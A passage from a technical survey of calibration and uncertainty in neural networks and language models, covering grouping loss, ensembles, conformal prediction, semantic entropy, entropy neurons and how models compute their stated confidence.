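They tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration, on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects in forms such as paintings, toys and tattoos. ConvNeXt, for example, became calibrated on average but remained strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They also tested BART, a language model that they had fine-tuned to recognise five topics of questions, and found grouping loss on five new topics but not on the original five.

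The results for familiar data are weaker evidence than those for unfamiliar data. The method gives only a lower bound, and a tree built on the network's features cannot detect differences that those features don't capture. Multicalibration also limits this kind of spread, but only between groups that its auditors can identify.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Irreducible loss corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and can't be removed by a better model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and for a calibrated model it is the grouping loss.

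In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. The model gives every scan in a certain group a 50% chance of needing one. Perhaps each scan is ambiguous, and doctors would be split on it. Or perhaps half of the scans clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly do not, but the model cannot distinguish them. The prediction is calibrated in both situations, but the hospital might want a better scanner in the first and a better model in the second.

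A single probability cannot express this difference. Data with one label per scan and no repeated scans cannot reveal it either, because both situations produce half positive and half negative labels in no discernible order. A second, independent label for each scan makes it possible to tell them apart, since the two doctors will disagree about half of the time if every scan is ambiguous and never if every scan is clear.

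The same idea measures the spread of true probabilities in the earlier example. If every case that receives 0.7 had a true probability of 0.7, two independent labels for the same case would both be positive 49% of the time. If half the cases have a true probability of 0.4 and half have 1.0, this happens 58% of the time, the average of 0.4² and 1². The difference of 0.09 is the grouping loss.

Ahdritz and colleagues build a general theory on this observation. A higher-order predictor outputs a distribution over probabilities, such as "0.4 or 1.0, equally likely", instead of one probability. It is higher-order calibrated if, among the inputs that receive this output, half really have a true probability of 0.4 and half 1.0. Its uncertainty then splits as follows, where H is the entropy and p is drawn from the predicted distribution:

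H(average of p) = average of H(p) + the rest.

The first term on the right is the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the rest is its estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Anyone can compute this split for any higher-order predictor, but it may bear no relation to the true uncertainty. They proved, without assumptions about the data, that under higher-order calibration the first term equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over all inputs that receive the same output.

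Full higher-order calibration would need unlimited labels per input. With k labels per input, one can get within a distance of order 1/√k. Two labels are enough if one measures uncertainty by p(1 − p) instead of entropy. One can also start from an ordinary calibrated model, collect sets of k labels for each group of inputs with the same prediction, and use the observed distribution of those sets as the group's new output. The theoretical bound implies that about 4,100 pairs of yes-or-no labels per group bring the error below 0.05 with 95% certainty.

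They tested this on CIFAR-10H, which provides at least 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They trained a ResNet on ordinary single labels, then used half of the relabelled images to estimate the distributions and half for testing. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two helped considerably. Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty showed objects that were closely cropped or seen from unusual angles, but that people recognised easily. Images with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were generally blurry or ambiguous.

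The method treats people's answers as independent draws from the true probabilities, so it would miss mistakes that people share. It also cannot handle outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a patient recovers. Ahdritz and colleagues argue that this limit is inherent in the task, since single labels cannot distinguish the two situations in the X-ray example.

### Deep ensembles

A more common way to get several probabilities for one input is to train several networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) proposed deep ensembles, which average the probabilities from networks that have the same architecture and training data but start from different random weights. If each of five networks is almost certain, but three choose class A and two choose class B, the ensemble gives A a probability of only about 60%. Averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree, so when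 the individual networks are overconfident, the ensemble is often better calibrated.

Many researchers also interpret disagreement among an ensemble's networks as epistemic uncertainty. This is plausible because networks trained on the same data should differ mainly where the data do not determine the answer. But the networks can also agree because they share an error. An ensemble is a higher-order predictor, so one could use several labels per input to test whether the spread of its predictions matches the true spread.

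Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, used artificial data with known probabilities to compare six methods, four of them based on neural networks. All six were reasonably well calibrated on familiar data. But none of the deep learning methods, which included two kinds of ensemble, consistently became more uncertain on inputs far from the training data. The researchers used only three datasets and warn against generalising from the study.

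They also explain why calibration on familiar data gives little guidance where data are scarce. If the only case seen so far was positive, the observed frequency is 100%. This is an unbiased estimate of the true frequency, but few people would bet on it. Assuming beforehand that all frequencies are equally likely gives an estimate of 67%, which is biased towards one half but more cautious. With thousands of cases, the two estimates are almost the same.

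### Disagreement and test error

If an ensemble is calibrated, one can estimate how often its members are wrong from how often they disagree. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random starting weights or a different order of examples. On new images, the two networks disagreed with each other about as often as each was wrong, so one could estimate the test error without any labels.

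To explain this, they considered an ensemble of all the networks that the training procedure could produce, each giving only its top prediction. The ensemble's probability for a class is the share of networks that predict it. In a two-class problem, one can group all inputs for which this share is q for class A.

- **Disagreement.** Two randomly chosen networks disagree if the first says A and the second B, or the reverse. The probability is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
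- **Error.** If the ensemble is calibrated, a fraction q of these inputs really belongs to A, and a random network is wrong on them with probability 1 − q. On the others it is wrong with probability q. The error rate is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is again 2q(1 − q).

The disagreement and the average error of one network are equal for every q, and therefore also on average, but they need not be equal for any single input. With q = 0.7, both are 42%, while the majority answer is wrong only 30% of the time. With many classes, the proof needs calibration for all the class probabilities together, not just for the top answer. If the ensemble is not perfectly calibrated, its calibration error in this sense bounds the difference between disagreement and error.

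The table shows results for 18-layer ResNets trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The calibration error is for ensembles of 100 networks.

| What differed between the networks | Test error (%) | Disagreement (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 | 4.4 |
| Training images | 34.1 | 35.4 | 4.9 |
| Starting weights | 33.7 | 30.7 | 9.8 |
| Order of examples | 33.5 | 30.2 | 10.1 |

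Disagreement was a better estimate when the ensemble was better calibrated, as the theory suggests. But the theory only covers the average over all pairs of networks. Jiang and colleagues were surprised that a single pair was usually enough, since ensembles of two are badly calibrated. They did not explain why the ensembles were calibrated.

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) replied that the result is simpler and less useful than it seems. If a model gives class k a probability of pₖ, two answers drawn at random from these probabilities differ with probability 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which is also the error rate that the probabilities predict. The theorem therefore means that a calibrated model predicts its average error correctly. This holds for a single network as well as for an ensemble.

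Their main objection is that the method is circular. Checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone with those labels can measure the error directly. They also found that calibration does not carry over from older data, so it cannot simply be assumed. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test set and on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10. On both sets, it also got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, where an error estimate matters most.

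This criticism of the theory is sound, and Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about it to their paper. The empirical pattern is more robust than the explanation. In Kirsch and Gal's tests, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement even as calibration deteriorated. Kirsch and Gal also note that disagreement between top answers measures total uncertainty, not just the epistemic part. A calibrated ensemble will split on an inherently ambiguous image however much its networks have learned.

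### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, without assuming that the model is calibrated. In the simplest version, one scores each of 99 held-out cases as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct class. The threshold is the 90th lowest score. For a new case, the set contains every class whose score is at or below it.

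If the new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, the score of its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct class. This argument works for any model, however badly calibrated, though a poor model produces large sets. Like temperature scaling, it fails under distribution shift.

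The guarantee is an average over all cases. If easy and hard cases are equally common, the sets might contain the right class for every easy case but only 80% of the hard ones, for an average of 90%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual input. Calibration is also an average, but over cases with the same prediction. Calibrated probabilities are more informative for decisions, because a set containing a benign and an aggressive tumour does not show whether the aggressive one has a 5% or a 50% chance.

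Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that no equally general guarantee of calibration is possible for models with continuous outputs. Even with unlimited held-out data, no method can guarantee calibration for every possible source of data unless the model's outputs divide the inputs into a countable number of groups. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling do not meet this condition because they keep as many different outputs as the network had.

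The impossibility arises because, as with single labels in the X-ray example, one never sees repeated outcomes for the same prediction if no two cases share a prediction. Cases with predictions near 0.7 might all have a 70% chance of a positive label, or each label might depend on the exact prediction in a pattern too fine to detect. Binning solves this by giving many cases the same output, but it also merges cases that the model had distinguished, which increases the grouping loss. The impossibility applies to exact calibration, whereas one can estimate smCE whatever the source of the data, because it ignores such fine patterns.

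### Semantic entropy

A language model's possible answers are too numerous for an ordinary prediction set, and many differ only in wording. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping sampled answers by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in *Nature* in 2024 to detect hallucinations. If the answers are divided equally between two meanings, the semantic entropy is 0.69. If half share one meaning and the rest are divided equally among five others, it is 1.50, although the semantic confidence is 50% in both cases.

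High semantic entropy indicates that the model is making up an answer that would change if it were asked again. Semantic entropy does not detect errors that the model makes consistently. It also does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because answers vary both when the model lacks a fact and when a question has several good answers. Because entropy is not a probability of being right, researchers mostly judged it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

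Lamb and colleagues used this score to compare their fitted temperature with the fixed temperatures used in earlier work, 0.5 by Kuhn and colleagues and 1 by Farquhar and colleagues. They sampled ten answers per question from three assistants with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC for one of them, Qwen-2.5-7B. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, and each question in SQuAD comes with a passage that contains the answer.

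| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature | Temperature varying by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 | 0.843 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 | 0.579 |

The fitted temperature also generally improved the calibration of semantic confidence. On SQuAD, where the models were already well calibrated, most of the gain was in telling right answers from wrong ones. A single temperature can improve more than calibration here because it changes which answers a language model writes and which meaning is most common, whereas in an image classifier it does not change the order of the classes.

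The more flexible method, which chooses a temperature for each token, did worse. Lamb and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on filler words, which are frequent but have little effect on meaning. Their results cover only short factual answers. Their scoring was somewhat lenient, because they counted a response as correct if any of up to four samples from the most common group matched the reference answer.

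### Ensembles of language models

Comparing the models in an ensemble can isolate epistemic uncertainty in language models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much of this uncertainty such ensembles reveal. The paper starts from the split of the loss described above. If a model's next-token probabilities are calibrated, its cross-entropy is the irreducible loss plus the information about the next token that the context contains but the model does not use.

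Calibration seems a reasonable assumption here. Recalibrating 45 public base models lowered their loss by less than 0.34%.

They then divide the missing information into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part, or spread, is the amount by which the ensemble's loss is lower than the average loss of its members. The invisible part is the amount by which the ensemble's loss exceeds the irreducible loss. If the members have an average loss of 1.0, the ensemble has a loss of 0.9, and the irreducible loss is 0.5, then the spread is 0.1, which is a fifth of the total epistemic uncertainty of 0.5. The other four fifths come from errors that the members share, for instance because every member is too small.

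Across 72 comparisons of public models and 35 settings with small models trained for the study, the spread fell roughly as N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20. The invisible part fell faster, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33. For one family whose members differed only in their random seeds, the exponents were 0.16 for the spread and 0.24 for the invisible part. Making these models ten times larger therefore reduces the spread by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%. If the ensemble's spread made up 20% of the uncertainty before, it would make up 23% afterwards.

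Larger models thus disagree less, but their disagreement accounts for a growing share of their reducible loss. The size of this share is uncertain because nobody knows the irreducible loss of natural text, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could only estimate within a range. The law for the disagreement does not depend on that estimate. If both trends continue, an ensemble should eventually predict better than a single larger model with the same training budget. In most of the researchers' tests the larger model was still better, although ensembles sometimes did better on specialised text such as chess games and chemical formulas.

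Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so many methods vary a single model near the end of training. This removes much of the spread. If the members share a fraction s of their training, the fraction of the spread lost is about

0.857 · s^0.445.

Branching halfway through training lost 63% of the spread, and branching after 90% of training lost an estimated 82%. Freezing the model and training only small adapters reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four compared with branching at the same point. The members of an ensemble built from one finished model are therefore likely to share many errors that disagreement among independently trained models would have revealed.

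## Calibration and the interpretation of networks (2017 to 2026)

An ensemble's disagreement indicates how uncertain its networks are, but not how any one of them computes its confidence. Interpretability research tries to explain what the numbers in a network mean and how the network computes them. A calibrated probability is one of the few of these numbers whose meaning anyone can check. Researchers have looked inside language models for the parts that set this probability and for information about the model's own answers.

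### What a calibrated output means

In 2017, Guo and colleagues gave interpretability as a reason to want calibrated networks. People find a network's decisions hard to follow, but they have an intuition for probabilities. A logit of 2.2 means nothing to a doctor, but the doctor can check the corresponding probability of 90% by counting how many of the scans given that probability show disease, without knowing anything about the network's layers.

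Calibration gives a 90% prediction a meaning, but only for a group of cases. Suppose a network gives 1,000 scans a 90% chance of pneumonia, and 900 of them show it. The network may have detected inflamed lungs, or a mark left by the portable scanner that the hospital uses for its sickest patients. It could be calibrated either way, and the 90% doesn't explain the prediction for any one patient. The patients may also have very different true probabilities of pneumonia, and grouping loss measures this spread.

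The meaning also depends on where the cases come from. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that their definition of semantic calibration always refers to a particular set of questions. If the hospital starts to use the portable scanner for everyone, a network that relies on the scanner's mark will lose its calibration, while one that detects inflamed lungs may keep it. Calibration also does not require any change to a network's internal workings, since temperature scaling can calibrate the outputs without changing any layer.

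### Neurons that adjust confidence

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a language model that set its confidence. At each position in a text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, a step called LayerNorm rescales this list to a standard size. The unembedding matrix then turns the list into one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

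Some neurons in the last layer have unusually large output weights but hardly affect the logits directly. Weight decay penalises large weights, so these neurons probably serve a purpose. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons because changing their activation strongly affects the entropy of the model's predictions.

Stolfo and colleagues traced the effect to LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions. This increases the residual stream's norm, so LayerNorm scales the whole vector down more, including the part that determines the logits.

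For example, suppose the part that determines the logits has length 3. If an entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it, the total length becomes 5, by Pythagoras' theorem. LayerNorm rescales the list to the same length with or without the neuron, so the neuron reduces the logits to about three fifths of their size, which is equivalent to a temperature of 5/3. If the model was choosing between two tokens and gave one a probability of 90%, it now gives that token 79%.

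Entropy neurons therefore act much like temperature scaling inside the network, but the temperature can differ between positions. They can lower confidence where errors are likely without lowering it elsewhere, which a fixed temperature cannot do.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average over many texts and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding LayerNorm's scale fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it. Entropy neurons also exist in several other model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

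One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right, but prevents very high losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active in repeated text. The researchers repeated a sequence of 100 tokens so that the model could predict the second half of the text by copying the first. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-half average, the entropy of the predictions in the second half fell by up to 70%. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation close to its level in the first half. Lowering the model's confidence has no benefit in these artificial texts, where the repetition never stops, but in ordinary text a repeated phrase can end differently the second time.

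Stolfo and colleagues were the first to describe token-frequency neurons, which adjust confidence in another way. These neurons add a multiple *a* of the logarithm of each token's frequency to its logit. This multiplies the token's probability by its frequency to the power *a*, before the softmax function rescales the probabilities. If one token is 100 times as common as another and *a* is 0.1, the odds of the common token over the rare one rise about 1.6-fold. Unlike entropy neurons, token-frequency neurons can change which token is most likely.

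The researchers studied them in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, whose training text is public. The less confident the model was, the closer its predictions tended to be to the overall token frequencies. Replacing the activations of five selected neurons with their averages changed the loss, but much less when the researchers held the logits fixed along the direction of the log frequencies. One of these neurons moved predictions towards the overall frequencies by making common tokens less likely. This worked because the model was otherwise predicting common tokens more often than their frequency justified.

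These experiments measured entropy and loss, not calibration. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing LayerNorm's variable scale with a constant, one block at a time. Entropy neurons cannot work without a variable scale, and averaging the activations of the three strongest ones in GPT-2 Medium no longer had any effect. The model also became overconfident. Its ECE rose from about 1.9% to 3.4%, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. But removing LayerNorm affects every layer, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that overconfidence increased too much for the entropy neurons to be the only cause.

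It is unclear whether entropy neurons also explain the overconfidence of post-trained models. They might, because they can produce a change in temperature, and Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of such a model on three sets of questions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found mostly the same entropy neurons in base and post-trained models, with very similar weights, and concluded that they cannot explain the change in confidence. This comparison is not conclusive, because neurons with the same output weights can still be more or less active after post-training.

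### Confidence from layer to layer

The last layer may only finish an adjustment that begins earlier. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after every layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. They used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. In Phi-2, a small language model with 32 layers, accuracy began to rise at about layer 22 and settled by layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell, so the model became overconfident and then less so, although its accuracy hardly changed. Three Llama and Mistral models showed similar patterns.

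The unembedding matrix is suited to the output of the last layer, so it may give a distorted picture of earlier layers. The pattern was also clearest on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks, accuracy kept rising through the layers, which made changes in calibration hard to separate from changes in accuracy.

Joshi and colleagues averaged the directions in which the last three layers changed Phi-2's residual stream. Adding a small vector in this average direction lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked for other subjects and for TruthfulQA, but it did not transfer to Mistral or Llama 2. This is causal evidence that the direction affects confidence, but the researchers added the same vector for every question, so it may have just lowered the model's confidence on all of them, as a higher temperature would.

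They also deleted the directions that the unembedding matrix scales least, to see whether calibration depends on them. ECE changed only slightly, and not always for the worse. This provides little evidence about entropy neurons, because the deletion does not change the length of the residual stream, so the neurons can still act through LayerNorm.

Other studies have found better calibration before the last layer. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that, for questions in languages other than English, confidence computed from late-intermediate layers was better calibrated than confidence from the last one. It compared each layer's confidence with the accuracy of the model's final answer, whereas Joshi and colleagues used the accuracy of that layer's own answer. It also tested mostly post-trained models, so the two results need not conflict. Joshi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by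 Wang and Zhang, in which image classifiers were best calibrated in their middle layers and less well calibrated towards the last.

### How models compute stated confidence

The confidence that a language model states in words can differ from the probabilities it gives its answers, so the two may be computed separately. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined whether a model computes its stated confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or computes it while answering and stores the result.

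Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a level of confidence. A language model processes text from left to right, so at the line break it has no information that this request will follow. The researchers still found several signs that the model's confidence is already present there.

- **Steering.** They added a vector that represents the difference between high and low confidence to the residual stream. At the line break, this changed the stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the model states its confidence, it worked best in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token directly after the line break.
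- **Swapping.** They replaced the activations at the line break with those from another question. If the model had stated low confidence for the other question and high confidence for this one, its stated confidence fell. Swaps between two questions with high confidence changed much less.
- **Blocking.** In a version with a shorter prompt, they stopped the last token from drawing on the line break, which changed up to 21% of the ratings. Stopping it from drawing on the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control. The last token therefore does not seem to assess the answer afresh.

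In the longer prompt, blocking the connection between the line break and the last token had no effect, possibly because the information passed through the tokens in between instead.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence merely reflects the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Six measures based on these probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Interventions at the position where the model begins its answer had no effect on stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates the finished answer separately. However, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

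In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another predicted the confidence it would state. On new questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation and the confidence probe up to 85%. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. Miao and Ungar infer that the model's activations contain information about its accuracy that it does not use when stating its confidence.

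The small cosine is weak evidence for this, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also make similar predictions, because activations are correlated. When the researchers instead compared the average activations for high and low values of each quantity, the cosine reached 0.26. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem and state its confidence in the same response.

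Their evidence that the confidence direction controls stated confidence is stronger. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along this direction lowered its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 18% or raised it to 86%. Steering with directions found in base models also changed the stated confidence of their post-trained versions. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to estimate expected accuracy and steered the stated confidence to match it, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The evidence for the accuracy probe is only correlational, since they did not show that the model uses the accuracy direction.

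*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests that training for calibrated stated confidence mainly changes how late layers translate a signal the pretrained model already has. The evidence is a comparison of how activations are arranged before and after training, so it is correlational too.

### Self-assessment and unfamiliar questions

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models are calibrated about meaning because they can predict their own answers. If so, researchers should be able to find these predictions in a model before it starts to answer. Calibration alone does not prove that the predictions exist, because a model with the same confidence in every answer can also be calibrated. Better evidence would be a prediction that varies from question to question and matches the model's results.

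In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues looked for this in two ways. In the first, a model answered a question and then judged whether its answer was true. Without examples in the prompt, the probability it gave to "true" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model several of its other answers to the same question also helped, especially when the answers were short.

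In the second, they trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether the models would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share of correct answers as the target. The table gives results for a model with 52 billion parameters, trained either on trivia alone or on the first four tasks. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage. A model that always predicted 50% would have a squared loss of 0.25.

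| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Squared loss, trivia only | Squared loss, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The model trained on trivia was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often badly calibrated on other tasks. On arithmetic, it separated the problems it could solve from the others very well, yet its squared loss was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to nearly all questions and did much worse than always answering 50% would have. On GSM8K, the model was mostly underconfident after training on trivia and overconfident after training on four tasks, though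 GSM8K was unfamiliar in both cases.

A model could also predict its own results well by learning which questions are hard for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, so the predictions contain some information about the particular model.

Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model to make the predictions, so these experiments do not show that the information was in the model beforehand. Nakkiran and colleagues' adapter test has a similar limitation, since it measures how easily a model can learn to predict its answers. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe leaves the model unchanged and uses activations from before the answer, so it is better evidence that information about accuracy is already present. But Kumaran and colleagues'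 probes also found information about confidence at positions where changing the activations had no effect, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses that information.

### Comparison with the theories

Entropy neurons fit the theory of local optimality well, because the theory assumes that a network can easily make gentle corrections to its outputs, and a few of these neurons are enough to rescale all the logits. This does not show that training created the neurons because rescaling lowered the loss, although their effect on loss makes that plausible.

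The overconfidence of the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm is harder to explain. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned them with cross-entropy, and a slightly higher temperature should have reduced both their overconfidence and their loss. A network can raise its temperature by shrinking its last weights, so according to the theory, training should have done this. But the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium for only 500 steps and added a second loss to keep the activations stable, so this is at most a mild counterexample.

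The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues concerns the probabilities with which a model produces its answers, not the confidence it states afterwards. It is therefore compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models evaluate an answer after writing it, not before. None of the studies described here tested the theory causally, which one could do by removing the information about likely answers from a base model's activations and checking whether its semantic calibration got worse.

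Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that a model can become more certain while reasoning without getting closer to the right answer. If a model moves from giving the right and wrong answers a probability of 50% each to giving the right answer 10% and the wrong one 90%, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, but the right answer becomes less likely.

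Calibration would rule this out on average. Let p(a) be the probability of answer a before a reasoning step and q(a) its probability afterwards. Suppose that, among all cases with the same p and q, each answer is right with frequency q(a). The average change in the log-probability of the right answer is then

Σ q(a) · log(q(a)/p(a)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p and so is never negative.

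In tests with sixteen models, however, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that falling entropy did not reliably make the right answer more likely in base models. Base models therefore probably lack this strict kind of calibration while they reason, even though they are often calibrated when they answer immediately. One possible reason is that most reasoning in their training text leads to the right answer, so they give a high probability to whatever answer their reasoning suggests, even when that reasoning is wrong. The link between falling entropy and correctness was generally stronger in post-trained models, and a controlled experiment showed that it can emerge during supervised fine-tuning. It could weaken again when the problems were too hard for the model.
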